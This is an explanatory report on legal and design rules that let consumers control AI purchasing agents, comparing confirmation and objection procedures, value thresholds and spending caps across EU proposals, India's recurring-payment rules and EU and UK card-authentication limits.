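# Value-threshold rules for automated purchases: confirmation for large contracts, objection for small ones

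## Confirmation, objection and spending limits

A purchasing agent is software that can select, order and pay for goods or services on a consumer's behalf, based on a task or standing instruction. Its orders usually create contracts that bind the consumer, who may never have looked at them. One proposal for keeping the consumer in control applies different rules depending on the value of the purchase. The agent must get the consumer's confirmation before a large purchase, but before a small one it only has to give the consumer time to object.

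An agent might reorder coffee pods at $12 a box when the household runs low, and also find a $900 flight for a trip the buyer asked it to plan.

Under confirmation, the buyer gets a request to approve each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool that OpenAI launched in November 2026, already works this way. The buyer reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The buyer would have to do this for both the $900 flight and the $12 box of coffee pods. If the buyer is asleep, neither purchase happens, and by morning the fare may have gone up and there may be no coffee.

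Under objection, the agent notifies the buyer that it will, for example, order pods for $12 at six o'clock unless the buyer stops it. The European Law Institute, a non-profit that drafts proposals for European law, sketched this procedure for purchasing agents, which it calls "digital assistants", in *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023). A phone notification announces that a contract is about to be made, and the buyer then has a brief window to react. If the buyer is asleep, the agent orders the pods, and it would also buy the $900 ticket if objection applied to flights.

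It is safest to define confirmation and objection by what happens if the buyer does not respond, because their screens can look almost the same. Under confirmation, the agent concludes the contract only if the buyer says yes. Under objection, the agent informs the buyer of a planned contract and concludes it unless the buyer stops it within the objection window, which is the time between the notice and the moment the purchase becomes binding. Words like "review" and "user control" fit either procedure. A screen with a "Buy" button, a "Cancel" button and a countdown uses objection if the agent places the order when the countdown ends, and confirmation if the planned order lapses.

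### Autonomy, caps and thresholds

Under full autonomy, the agent buys without prior notice, and the buyer learns of the purchase from a receipt or card statement. An objection rule can unintentionally work in almost the same way. For example, if the agent gives notice at three in the morning and allows two minutes to object, the buyer has little more say than with no notice.

A spending cap is an amount the agent may not exceed, per purchase or per period. A value threshold only changes the procedure: above it, a purchase needs the buyer's confirmation, rather than going ahead unless the buyer objects. Suppose the buyer sets a threshold of $100 (an arbitrary figure). The agent can then book the flight once the buyer confirms. If the buyer also sets a cap of $500 per purchase, the agent cannot book the flight, even with confirmation, until the buyer raises the cap.

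The table shows what becomes of the two purchases if the buyer never responds to anything.

| Setting | $12 refill | $900 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Purchase | Purchase |
| Objection at every price | Purchase | Purchase |
| Confirmation at every price | No purchase | No purchase |
| Threshold of $100 | Purchase | No purchase |
| Full autonomy with a cap of $500 per purchase | Purchase | No purchase |

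The last two rows have the same outcome only because the buyer is silent. Their rules also share a weakness, since both apply to one purchase at a time. Forty boxes of pods cost $480, but each box falls below both the threshold and the cap. A cap per period prevents this. With a limit of $50 a month, the agent has to stop after four boxes. A cap also keeps working when nobody reads the messages, whereas the only protection below the threshold is a buyer who notices and reacts.

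### The right of withdrawal

EU consumers already have a right of withdrawal for many online purchases. It is easy to confuse with an objection window, but it undoes an existing contract, whereas an objection prevents one from being formed.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU on consumer rights* (2011), a consumer can withdraw from a distance contract within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts when the buyer takes possession of the goods or, for services, on the day of the contract. For regular deliveries, such as a standing order for coffee, it starts with the first delivery. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, but can wait until the goods come back or the buyer proves they were sent. The buyer normally pays the return postage. Since 19 June 2026, online shops have also had to offer an easy-to-find withdrawal function throughout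 the period, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*.

The exclusions matter a good deal for purchasing agents, because they cover many things people would like to delegate. The main ones are:

- goods that spoil quickly, which takes in much of a grocery order
- goods made to the buyer's specifications or clearly personalised
- sealed goods that the buyer has opened and that hygiene or health protection makes unsuitable for return
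- hotel rooms, car hire, catering and leisure bookings for a specific date or period
- digital content, once supply has begun with the buyer's express consent and acknowledgement that the right is lost
- services that the trader has fully performed, on similar conditions

Most of the directive does not apply to passenger transport, so the $900 flight carries no right of withdrawal. An EU buyer could return an unopened box of pods, but postage might cost most of the $12. The right is therefore of little use for these two purchases, though it would be much more useful for a $900 laptop.

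The European Law Institute considered an additional grace period for contracts that agents conclude, but preferred a chance to object beforehand because many of these contracts already come with a right of withdrawal, which would overlap with a grace period. Where they do not, the Institute would rather review the list of exclusions from that right. Objecting beforehand also has a practical advantage, because no goods have been shipped that would need to be returned.

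### Two contracts and one buyer

Every purchase of this kind involves two contracts, which the European Law Institute calls Contract 1 and Contract 2. Contract 1 is between the buyer and the supplier of the agent. It may be a subscription to an app or the sale of a coffee machine with the agent built in. Contract 2 is between the buyer and the seller of whatever the agent orders, such as coffee pods or a flight.

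Confirmation and objection are hard to assign to either contract. The agent's supplier builds the request screen and the objection window, and is responsible for them under Contract 1. But the buyer's duty to pay arises under Contract 2 and is owed to an airline that may see only the order. If the notice never reached the buyer's phone, the airline has done nothing wrong and will expect its $900.

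The supplier may also have a stake in the sale. One of the Institute's examples is a coffee maker that counts the pods it uses and orders more from a trader connected to the manufacturer. Such a manufacturer has some reason to prefer that orders go through unless someone stops them.

Attribution, the legal rule that treats the agent's actions as the buyer's, binds the buyer to Contract 2. The European Law Institute applies it broadly, so that in relation to the seller even a decision nobody anticipated counts as the buyer's own, although national rules on mistake may still undo the contract. Without such a rule, sellers could not rely on any order an agent placed. The buyer takes any complaint about the agent to the agent's supplier, under Contract 1.

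Attribution alone would be harsh, because people could have to pay for things that no human chose. The Institute therefore accepts it only together with design duties that leave the buyer in control. The most important duty here is to let the buyer approve a contract, or object to it, before it binds. The Institute finds attribution generally unproblematic when the buyer has this kind of "ultimate control". It also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a contract the buyer failed to halt remains binding.

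This reasoning works better for confirmation than for objection. A confirmation is evidence that someone looked at the request, perhaps only briefly, but an objection window can expire without anyone seeing the notice. A buyer who was in hospital, or whose phone sorted the notice into advertisements, had control only in theory but is still bound. The Institute nevertheless leaned towards objection in 2023 because it better suits the purpose of automating purchases. That preference is reasonable if notices reach buyers and give them enough time to object, but it is hard to defend otherwise. The Institute's later model rules, which the *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises, allow either procedure and limit attribution when an agent departs from reasonable expectations.

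The rules requiring confirmation for large contracts and allowing objection to small ones are proposals. EU consumer law does not itself regulate how contracts are formed, and national laws differ. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds that EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on who carries the risk when an agent buys the wrong product or exceeds a spending limit.

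Objection may also not work at all for online purchases in the EU. The directive requires the trader to ensure that a consumer who places an electronic order explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, typically by pressing a clearly labelled button. If the trader fails to do so, the order does not bind the consumer. Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement on a person's behalf or whether a human must confirm separately. If a human must confirm, objection could fail even for a $12 order, since it lets a purchase go through without anyone pressing a button. The same problem would arise for the flight, because the button requirement is one of the few parts of the directive that apply to passenger transport.

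### The rule and its trade-off

Under the value-threshold rule, a purchasing agent needs the buyer's confirmation before concluding a contract above a set value. It may conclude any other contract unless the buyer objects within a set time.

A value threshold balances the burden of asking the buyer against the risk of making an unwanted purchase. Each request for confirmation takes some of the buyer's attention and delays the purchase, which can be expensive if, for example, a fare expires overnight. Frequent requests may also cause approval fatigue, in which people answer each request less carefully. Someone who has approved small household purchases all week may approve a flight without noticing that it leaves on the wrong day. The right balance depends on how often purchases the agent makes without asking turn out to be unwanted, and how much those purchases cost the buyer.

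AI models could make shopping mistakes fairly often. Visa (2026) ran 22 models from 12 laboratories through 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. The models had to find out in conversation what the customer needed and buy nothing if no product fitted. They passed 57.2% of runs overall; the best performers passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%.

To rule out lucky guesses, Visa also required a model to uncover enough information to justify its decision. A run could therefore fail even though the product was suitable, so the remaining 42.8% should not be read as the share of purchases that buyers would regret. The tasks were also hard because the customer starts with only a vague idea of the television and the model has to draw out the rest. Reordering the same pods as last month involves almost none of this, so the failure rate for such orders should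 be far lower. The results are more relevant to first-time purchases of complicated products, many of which are expensive enough to exceed a threshold anyway.

Contract value is a useful but incomplete basis for deciding which purchases need confirmation, because it measures how much a single mistake can cost but not how likely the mistake is. A cheap first-time purchase from an unfamiliar seller may be more likely to go wrong than an expensive annual renewal. The rule directs the buyer's attention to the purchases where one error would cost the most, so some small errors will get through.

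### Purchasing agents in late 2026

Agents can now carry a purchase through to payment. Busch lists buying from online shops, booking airline tickets and switching electricity providers among the tasks they can perform. ChatGPT Wallet, which launched first for US subscribers to the Pro plan, lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay by card without access to the card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase, so confirmation is required at any price. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, even a refund needs the user's approval. The agent notices a price drop on a television the user has already bought, and starts a refund request "once you approve".

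Use of AI shopping agents is still modest. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites figures from the consultancy Bain showing that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Wahba also reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Some shops, including Amazon, keep agents out altogether, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

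OpenAI expects that users will eventually stop approving each purchase and instead let agents buy within set parameters, such as spending limits, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Such parameters determine what an agent may buy, but not whether the buyer hears about a purchase before it happens.

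## What European proposals ask of a purchasing assistant

The European Law Institute has proposed that suppliers of purchasing agents should have to give buyers a say before a contract becomes binding. It first described this duty in 2023, without distinguishing between cheap and expensive purchases. That distinction appears most clearly in a July 2026 paper by Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück who helped lead the Institute's project. Busch suggested that the law might have to require confirmation above a certain value.

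### The controls proposed in 2023

The European Law Institute wrote its 2023 interim report to find out whether EU consumer law could cope if many consumers used purchasing agents. To justify attribution, it wanted every agent supplied to consumers to have three controls:

- a chance to approve a contract, or object to it, before it binds
- the ability to set and review the parameters that the agent uses to reach its decisions
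- the right to suspend the agent or disconnect it

A household that has its coffee pods reordered automatically might set a particular roast and a top price of $15 a box as its parameters. It could suspend the orders during a month abroad. Neither control helps with an order that meets every parameter but is still unwanted, perhaps because a friend has just given the household three boxes. To prevent such an order, the buyer needs the chance to approve it or object to it.

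Suppliers preset some parameters, such as which traders a coffee machine can order from. The Institute wanted suppliers to disclose these presets and consumers to be able to set and change parameters themselves. It also considered requiring agents to serve only the consumer's interests, but thought full disclosure of conflicts of interest would be more workable.

The Institute did not settle the scope of the right to suspend, because it may depend on how suppliers make their money, especially when the agent is part of a physical product. A manufacturer that sells its coffee machine cheaply and profits from the pods would lose income whenever an owner switched off reordering.

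These requirements would be design duties, similar to those in product safety law. They would fall on the agent's supplier, so a shop that sells coffee pods would not have to build an objection window. The Institute left agents that consumers build themselves, for example from open-source software, to the second stage of its project. This leaves a gap, because a home-made agent has no supplier to bear these duties.

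### Why the Institute preferred objection

The Institute preferred objection to approval only because objection suits automation. Someone who has to approve every box of pods still has to deal with each order, and the assistant saves them only the typing.

The argument is sensible, but the Institute had little evidence of how buyers would behave. It acknowledged that it had no robust market data on such agents and that consumer demand was hard to gauge. At the time, few people had automated the decision to buy, except through automatically renewing subscriptions. The preference for objection follows from the purpose of agents, but nobody had yet observed whether buyers read the notices and react in time.

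The argument also gets weaker as purchases become rarer and larger. Approving a $900 flight once a year takes perhaps a minute, so an objection rule would save the buyer very little, and a mistake would be expensive. For a household that orders pods every three weeks, the same rule saves about 17 decisions a year, and a mistake costs $12. The Institute did not draw this contrast, but its argument for objection leads fairly naturally to different procedures for the two purchases.

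The Institute argues against a grace period because it would overlap with the right of withdrawal. That argument supports confirmation and objection equally, since both let the buyer stop a purchase before it is made. Flights are excluded from the right of withdrawal, so without a grace period their buyers could not withdraw after purchase unless legislators changed the exclusions.

The Institute did consider requiring express consent for one kind of contract, where a digital service costs no money but the consumer has to provide personal data. It suggested that an agent might have to leave such a contract unfinished until the consumer expressly consents to providing the data. A value threshold would miss these contracts because their price is zero.

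### Article 6 of the model rules

The European Law Institute's Fellows adopted model rules from the second stage of the project on 15 April 2025, according to the Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules cover the design of agents, the contract under which a consumer gets one, the contracts the agent concludes and the supplier's liability to third parties. Businesses' duties vary with their size, according to the Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. The observers included the European Commission, the consumer organisation BEUC and the retail association EuroCommerce.

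The Institute has no power to legislate, so its model rules are binding only if a legislature enacts them or the parties to a contract adopt them.

Article 6 deals with the buyer's control over purchases. Marie Jull Sørensen, a law professor at Aalborg University and one of the project's leaders, presented it at a webinar in June 2025. According to the European Law Institute's summary of her talk, suppliers must use either a confirmation model or an objection model, or let consumers opt out entirely.

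"Opt out" could mean opting out of the checks, which gives the agent full autonomy so that the pods arrive without notice, or opting out of automated buying, so that the agent orders nothing. The second reading fits better with the summary's description of Article 6 as preserving consumer control, although it overlaps with the right to switch the agent off. The first would let buyers give up the control that the Institute had used to justify attribution. That may be a reasonable freedom, but a supplier should not treat one sentence in a webinar summary as permission to offer full autonomy.

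The same sentence is somewhat unclear about who chooses the procedure. On a literal reading, the supplier does, so a company could offer only the objection procedure. A buyer who wanted to confirm flights would then have to find another agent.

The summary gives no default or minimum length for the objection window, and it does not mention global settings, per-contract settings or contract value. It therefore provides no evidence that Article 6 or the official comments on it treat large and small purchases differently. Anyone designing a product to comply with Article 6 needs the wording of the rules. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also lists, among the project's publications, a 44-page article on the rules that Busch, Sørensen and their two co-leaders published in June 2025.

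An agent with a value threshold would probably comply with Article 6 as the summary describes it. It would use objection for the pods and confirmation for the flight, so every contract would go through one of the two models. An agent that used objection for both would also comply, so Article 6, as described, allows a value threshold but does not require one.

Two other articles affect what the buyer knows when a request or notice arrives. Article 12 requires suppliers to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and Article 15 requires them to warn users when they become aware of a problematic trading partner. Such a warning can matter more than the price. If the agent plans to order $12 of pods from a shop that often fails to deliver, the buyer has good reason to object but probably won't unless the notice mentions the problem.

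### Criticism of the model rules

Two speakers at the webinar worried that the rules might be too demanding for suppliers. Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, thought some of the liability provisions could be burdensome enough to discourage innovation. She also worried about fairness to traders when an agent behaves unpredictably.

Tang also questioned the theory behind the rules. The Institute treats a digital assistant as a tool, not as a legal agent with authority to act for another person, but Tang found that the rules had features of agency law. The classification could matter for a value threshold because, under agency law, it matters what the agent had authority to do. A buyer who requires confirmation above $100 might then argue that the software had no authority to buy a $900 ticket without confirmation. That argument is harder to make if the software is only a tool.

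Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads a unit in the European Commission's justice department, praised the rules for making the law more certain. But he cautioned that some provisions might impose overly rigid obligations, and he asked for a better balance between innovation and consumer protection. His view matters because the Commission proposes EU legislation.

The summary does not link either speaker's criticism to Article 6, which looks like one of the more flexible provisions because it lets suppliers choose the procedure. A notification with a timer is an ordinary feature of a phone app, and liability for an agent's mistakes could cost suppliers far more than complying with Article 6. Staudenmayer's objection would apply more strongly to a compulsory value threshold, since lawmakers would have to set an amount or a method for calculating it, and suppliers could no longer choose the procedure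 for purchases above it.

In reply, Sørensen emphasised transparency, accountability and strong consumer safeguards. She was also open to using the rules as a basis for model contract terms. Her reply does not answer the point about cost, which would require figures that neither side seems to have offered. Contract terms would, however, make the obligations voluntary, so a supplier that found them too rigid could decline them.

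### Compulsory confirmation above a certain value

Busch made his suggestion in a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series, but the views are Busch's own.

Busch distinguishes between agents by how much the consumer is involved at the moment of purchase. If the consumer reviews and confirms each transaction, he thinks fairly light disclosure rules may be enough, because the consumer has a last chance to catch a bad decision. If the agent concludes contracts by itself within pre-set parameters, he wants stronger design requirements to make up for the missing check. He adds that mandatory "circuit-breakers" might be necessary, such as a renewed human confirmation above a certain transaction value or for certain product categories.

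The approval is "renewed" because the buyer has already authorised the agent in general terms, perhaps by asking it to plan a trip for under $2,000. Above the threshold, the buyer would also have to approve the particular flight.

Busch's suggestion is tentative. He does not specify an amount, product categories, or what should happen to a contract if the agent skips the confirmation. He also leaves open whether the law, the supplier or the buyer would set the amount. A statutory amount would protect people who never open the settings, but it would not adjust to what each buyer can afford.

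Busch's suggestion also covers only half of the value-threshold rule. Below the threshold, his agent acts within its parameters, and he does not ask for a notice before each purchase, so the pods could arrive without warning. The objection window for small purchases comes from the Institute's work, and the full rule combines it with Busch's circuit-breaker. Because Busch worked on both proposals, they should not count as independent support for the rule.

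Enforcement is also difficult, because a shop may see only the order and have no way of knowing whether the buyer confirmed it. Busch proposes that some consumer protection could be built into the technical protocols that agents and shops use to communicate, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol. With a value threshold, the shop's system could then reject a $900 order unless it came with a record of the buyer's confirmation, so the shop would not have to trust the agent's supplier to have followed the rule. But Busch thinks lawmakers can do this effectively only once it is clearer which protocols the market will adopt.

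### The Digital Fairness Act

Early in 2026, Busch still called purchases by AI agents the "blind spot" in the political debate (*The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law*). The European Commission has since taken up the subject in its proposed regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November. The regulation would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on manipulative design, influencer marketing and addictive features, among other things.

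Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) first assessed the proposal in *Digitalregeln* two days later. Busch considered its new rules on AI shopping agents especially important and said they aim to ensure that consumers have control over automated purchases. According to the introduction to the comments, AI agents are also among the subjects of new transparency duties.

A value threshold would serve the aim that Busch describes, but so would objection at every price, a spending cap or an off switch, so his description does not establish that the Commission has proposed a threshold. Two other early commentaries do not settle the matter either. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) confirms that the proposal covers agents acting on people's behalf but leaves those rules for a separate analysis. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*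 (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also postpones the question of whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

The proposal does require confirmation before a free trial becomes a paid subscription. Busch explains that consumers would get a reminder when the trial ends and would pay nothing unless they expressly confirmed the paid contract. The Commission is evidently prepared to require express confirmation where consumers would otherwise be charged for doing nothing.

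Busch approves of this rule but criticises it for covering only free trials. He would have liked it to include trials with a symbolic price, such as one euro. The rule as drafted might let a company avoid the confirmation requirement by charging that euro. A value threshold for purchasing agents would have the same problem, because any rule that depends on a price gives businesses a reason to set prices on whichever side of the threshold suits them.

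The proposal is less strict about addictive features such as autoplay, for which companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in.

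She mainly complains that the proposal leaves consumers to do too much of the work of protecting themselves. She was not writing about purchasing agents, but her complaint also applies to objection, since the purchase goes ahead unless the consumer acts. She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, whose repeated choices frustrated people and gave industry an argument for weaker rules. Requiring confirmation for every box of coffee pods could easily have the same effect. Together, her concerns fit reasonably well with requiring confirmation only when a purchase is important enough.

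The Digital Fairness Act is still a draft in December 2026, and Parliament and the Council must negotiate it before it can become law. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Busch and colleagues write that it should be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. In his July paper, Busch cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that agents could handle between 10% and 20% of online retail transactions in 2030. He considers acting too late riskier than acting too early, because business practices and market structures may be hard to change once established.

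Any breach of the new digital fairness duties would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU.

### Model contract terms

Contract terms could take effect sooner than a regulation, because businesses can adopt them without waiting for Parliament and the Council. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a project to turn the model rules into clauses that companies can use. The Institute is working with UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. UNCITRAL's 2024 model law on automated contracting covers the recognition and attribution of automated contracts, but it is a template for national legislation, with no ready-made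 clauses.

The project was due to run from December 2025 to November 2026, but the Institute may not have adopted or published the terms. The project description includes no draft clauses and does not mention a value threshold.

A European Commission expert group is preparing a separate set of model terms for AI contracting, along with guidance to help users choose a system. Busch, a member of the group, described these terms as forthcoming in July 2026. He expected them to draw on the UNCITRAL model law, and his account of them does not mention a value threshold either.

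The Institute's terms could be an agreement between the parties or general conditions for everyone who uses a platform. Platform conditions would especially suit a value threshold, because the buyer and seller would both have accepted the same rule. An airline selling through the platform would know that a $900 order needed the buyer's confirmation, and could check for it before issuing the ticket.

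## How payment rules already use value thresholds

The European proposals do not specify how large a purchase must be before the buyer has to confirm it. Payment law already sets specific amounts, which banks apply to everyday spending. A payment below the set amount can go through without a check, but for a larger one the payer has to authenticate by proving they are the account holder, for example with a PIN or a fingerprint.

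### India's recurring payments

India's rules for recurring payments come closest to the value-threshold rule, because they combine a threshold with advance notice and a chance to object. They apply to e-mandates, which are standing permissions to charge a customer repeatedly, as a subscription does. The payments can run over a card, a prepaid wallet or UPI, India's instant payment system. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, consolidated the rules in April 2026. Under the RBI's *Digital Payments* (2026), a mandate works as follows:

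1. **Registration.** The customer sets up the mandate once and authenticates. The mandate has an end date, and the customer can change or withdraw it at any time. If the amount varies from month to month, the customer can set a maximum for any single payment.
2. **First payment.** This also needs authentication, which the bank can combine with registration.
3. **Notice.** At least 24 hours before each later payment, the bank notifies the customer by text message, email or another channel the customer has chosen. The notice includes the merchant's name, the amount and the time of the debit.
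4. **Opt-out.** The customer can stop that one payment or cancel the whole mandate, but has to authenticate to do either.
5. **Debit.** If the customer does nothing, a payment of up to 15,000 rupees (somewhat under $200) goes through. A larger one needs authentication. After the debit, the bank sends a second notice that explains how to complain.

Up to 15,000 rupees, this is objection with a window of at least 24 hours. Above that, it is close to confirmation.

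The limit is higher for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills, which need authentication only above 100,000 rupees (roughly $1,000). The RBI does not give a reason for the difference in its rules, but failing to respond to a request to approve one of these payments can harm the customer. For example, a customer who overlooks a request to approve a premium might lose the insurance.

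The RBI's *Processing of e-mandates for recurring transactions* (2024) exempts automatic top-ups for road tolls and transit cards from advance notice. USISPF's *RBI issues notification on Processing of e-mandates for recurring transactions*, from a US-India business group, explains that these payments recur without a fixed schedule because they happen whenever the balance falls below an amount the customer has set. A driver whose balance runs out on the motorway can't reasonably wait 24 hours for a top-up. Coffee pods also run out at irregular times, but an agent can order them a few days early, which leaves the customer time to object.

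In the Indian procedure, the notice comes from the customer's bank, which has less to gain from a particular sale than the merchant does. A coffee machine manufacturer that sent notices about pods it sells would be less neutral. Customers must also authenticate to opt out, so stopping a small payment takes about as much work as approving a large one. This requirement presumably prevents a stranger with the customer's phone from cancelling an insurance premium. It would be a poor choice for a $12 box of pods, because a wrongly cancelled order does the household little harm and the extra step discourages objections.

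The rules also protect customers less than they might seem to. Both limits apply to single payments, and there is no weekly or monthly limit. The only customer-set limit that applies to a mandate payment is the maximum in the mandate itself, so someone who has capped card spending at 10,000 rupees could still pay 12,000 under a mandate that allows it.

### India's rollout

The RBI first allowed recurring card mandates in 2019 and tightened the rules on notices in a March 2021 framework. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), the RBI had to issue a clarification in October 2021 because of "operational frictions", notably over the timing and content of notices and the ways to opt out.

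That phrase is mild and leaves open how many payments failed and how many customers complained. Khaitan & Co single out difficulties with the messages and the opt-out, which banks and merchants had to build and connect, whereas a threshold is only a number in their systems. A designer of a purchasing agent should probably expect similar difficulties and test the notices before worrying much about the exact amount.

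Khaitan & Co write that successive circulars between 2022 and 2024 adjusted the thresholds and extended the rules to more kinds of payment as volumes grew. The 2026 text replaced eight earlier documents, the oldest from August 2019. A central bank can revise a limit by circular, but changing an amount written into an EU regulation would normally require approval from Parliament and the Council, unless the regulation let the Commission update it.

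### Small payments in the EU

The EU requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer has to provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, or a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows payment providers to skip this for small payments, within these limits:

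| Limit | Contactless payment in a shop | Remote payment, such as an online order |
|---|---|---|
| Single payment | €50 | €30 |
| Total since the last authentication | €150 | €100 |
| Number since the last authentication | Five | Five |

A payment must stay within the single limit and one of the two running limits. The UK inherited this wording, and its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tells providers to apply either the limit on total value or the limit on number of payments, but not both. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) adds that using the same limit in all cases may be less confusing for customers.

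The choice affects when the customer has to authenticate. Suppose a household in the EU orders €28 of coffee pods at a time, makes no other online payments and has just authenticated. For remote payments, the provider counts only previous payments towards both running limits, not the current order.

| Order | Previous total | Provider that counts euros | Previous payments | Provider that counts payments |
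|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | Exempt | 0 | Exempt |
| 2 | €28 | Exempt | 1 | Exempt |
| 3 | €56 | Exempt | 2 | Exempt |
| 4 | €84 | Exempt | 3 | Exempt |
| 5 | €112 | Authentication | 4 | Exempt |
| 6 | €0 | Exempt | 5 | Exempt |
| 7 | €28 | Exempt | 6 | Authentication |

The provider that counts euros has to authenticate the fifth order, after which its total restarts from zero. By then the household has spent €112 without authentication, despite the €100 limit. The most it could spend this way is €130, if it had spent exactly €100 and then made one more payment of €30. A provider that counts payments could let through six payments of €30, or €180. With €12 orders, counting payments is stricter, because it still requires authentication at the seventh order, while counting euros requires it only at the tenth.

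These are upper limits on an optional exemption, so a provider can ask for authentication earlier. It must also monitor payments for signs of fraud, whatever their size.

Running limits apply across several purchases, so they restrict spending that stays below the threshold for a single purchase. A thief with a stolen card can keep each purchase below €50 but soon reaches the running limit. An agent that split a large order into small ones would reach a similar limit if its supplier counted purchases since the buyer last confirmed one.

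The EU also exempts some payments of any amount from authentication because the payee is familiar or the payment is routine. If a customer repeatedly pays the same amount to the same payee, the provider must authenticate the first payment but not the rest. It can also skip authentication for payments to payees on a list that the customer has approved with authentication. Payments at parking and transport machines are exempt at any amount too, partly to avoid queues and accidents at toll gates. India exempts road tolls for similar reasons.

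### A ceiling that depends on the fraud rate

For larger remote payments, providers can use an exemption based on risk analysis. Its ceiling depends on how much fraud the provider has.

| Highest payment the provider can exempt | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. It includes payments that the customer authenticated, and money that the provider later recovered still counts as fraud. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can exempt payments up to €250. To reach the highest ceiling, €500, it would have to cut its rate to 0.01%, and a €900 flight would still be above the limit.

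Even below the ceiling, the provider has to analyse each payment in real time. It cannot use the exemption if it detects, for example, unusual spending, malware or a payee in a high-risk location. If its fraud rate rises above the maximum, it must tell the regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the maximum, it loses the exemption for that range. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the maximum. Auditors check the fraud-rate calculation every year.

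This exemption covered about 29% of the remote card payments that went through without strong authentication in 2024, more than any other exemption, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank.

The same design could work for purchasing agents. A supplier might start with a low threshold and be allowed a higher one as the share of unwanted purchases fell. This would avoid having to guess the right amount for every product in advance.

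The main difficulty would be measuring unwanted purchases. Victims of card fraud usually want their money back, so they have a reason to report it. A household that receives a box of pods it did not need may keep it without complaining. A supplier could also lower its recorded rate of unwanted purchases by making complaints difficult, so the supplier would need something like the auditors in the payment rules, and probably a survey of buyers.

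### The UK's contactless limits

The UK used the EU's approach for contactless payments until this year, but with higher limits. Before April 2020, British banks typically required a PIN above £30, according to the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025). From October 2021, the limits were £100 for a single payment and £300 in total or five payments in a row.

The FCA removed all three limits on 19 March 2026. Under the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), a provider can skip authentication for any contactless payment it identifies as low-risk. The UK still limits remote payments to £25 for one payment, and to £85 or five payments in a row.

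Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports that banks made no immediate changes when they became free to set their own limits, and the industry association UK Finance told customers that most of them would see no difference at first. Several payment firms had asked for a common limit on single payments because limits that varied between banks could confuse shoppers and shops. The FCA still describes limits as a clear way to identify low-risk payments and as easy for customers to understand. A fixed limit evidently has practical advantages even when the law no longer requires one.

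Of the 155 members of the public who responded to the consultation, 84% opposed the change. Many worried about fraud, and many wanted to set their own limits. Yet industry feedback to the FCA suggests that fewer than 1% of customers who can already change their personal limit do so.

The two figures do not contradict each other, because people who answer a consultation on card limits are not typical customers. Some customers may also leave the limit alone because £100 suits them. But the second figure is a warning for anyone who plans to let buyers choose their own value threshold, because almost all buyers would keep the supplier's preset. The FCA now wants providers to consider offering personal limits and to tell customers clearly when they are available, which may raise the second figure somewhat.

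Limits vary across other countries, which suggests that no amount is obviously correct. When the FCA compared them in 2025, the limit was equivalent to £71 in Switzerland and £42 in the EU. Canada had no legal limit, but its industry had agreed on about £135. In the United States, each provider set its own.

Phones have made the limits less important. Someone who pays with Apple Pay or Google Pay authenticates on the device, often with a fingerprint or face scan, and can then spend more than £100 without entering a PIN at the till. Because authentication takes only a second, buyers have little reason to skip it for small payments. ChatGPT Wallet's check on every purchase fits this pattern. But approving a purchase with a fingerprint is quick only because the buyer has already decided what to buy. If an agent picks a flight, the buyer still has to check that it is the right one, and a fingerprint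 makes that no faster than a PIN does.

### Fraud with and without authentication

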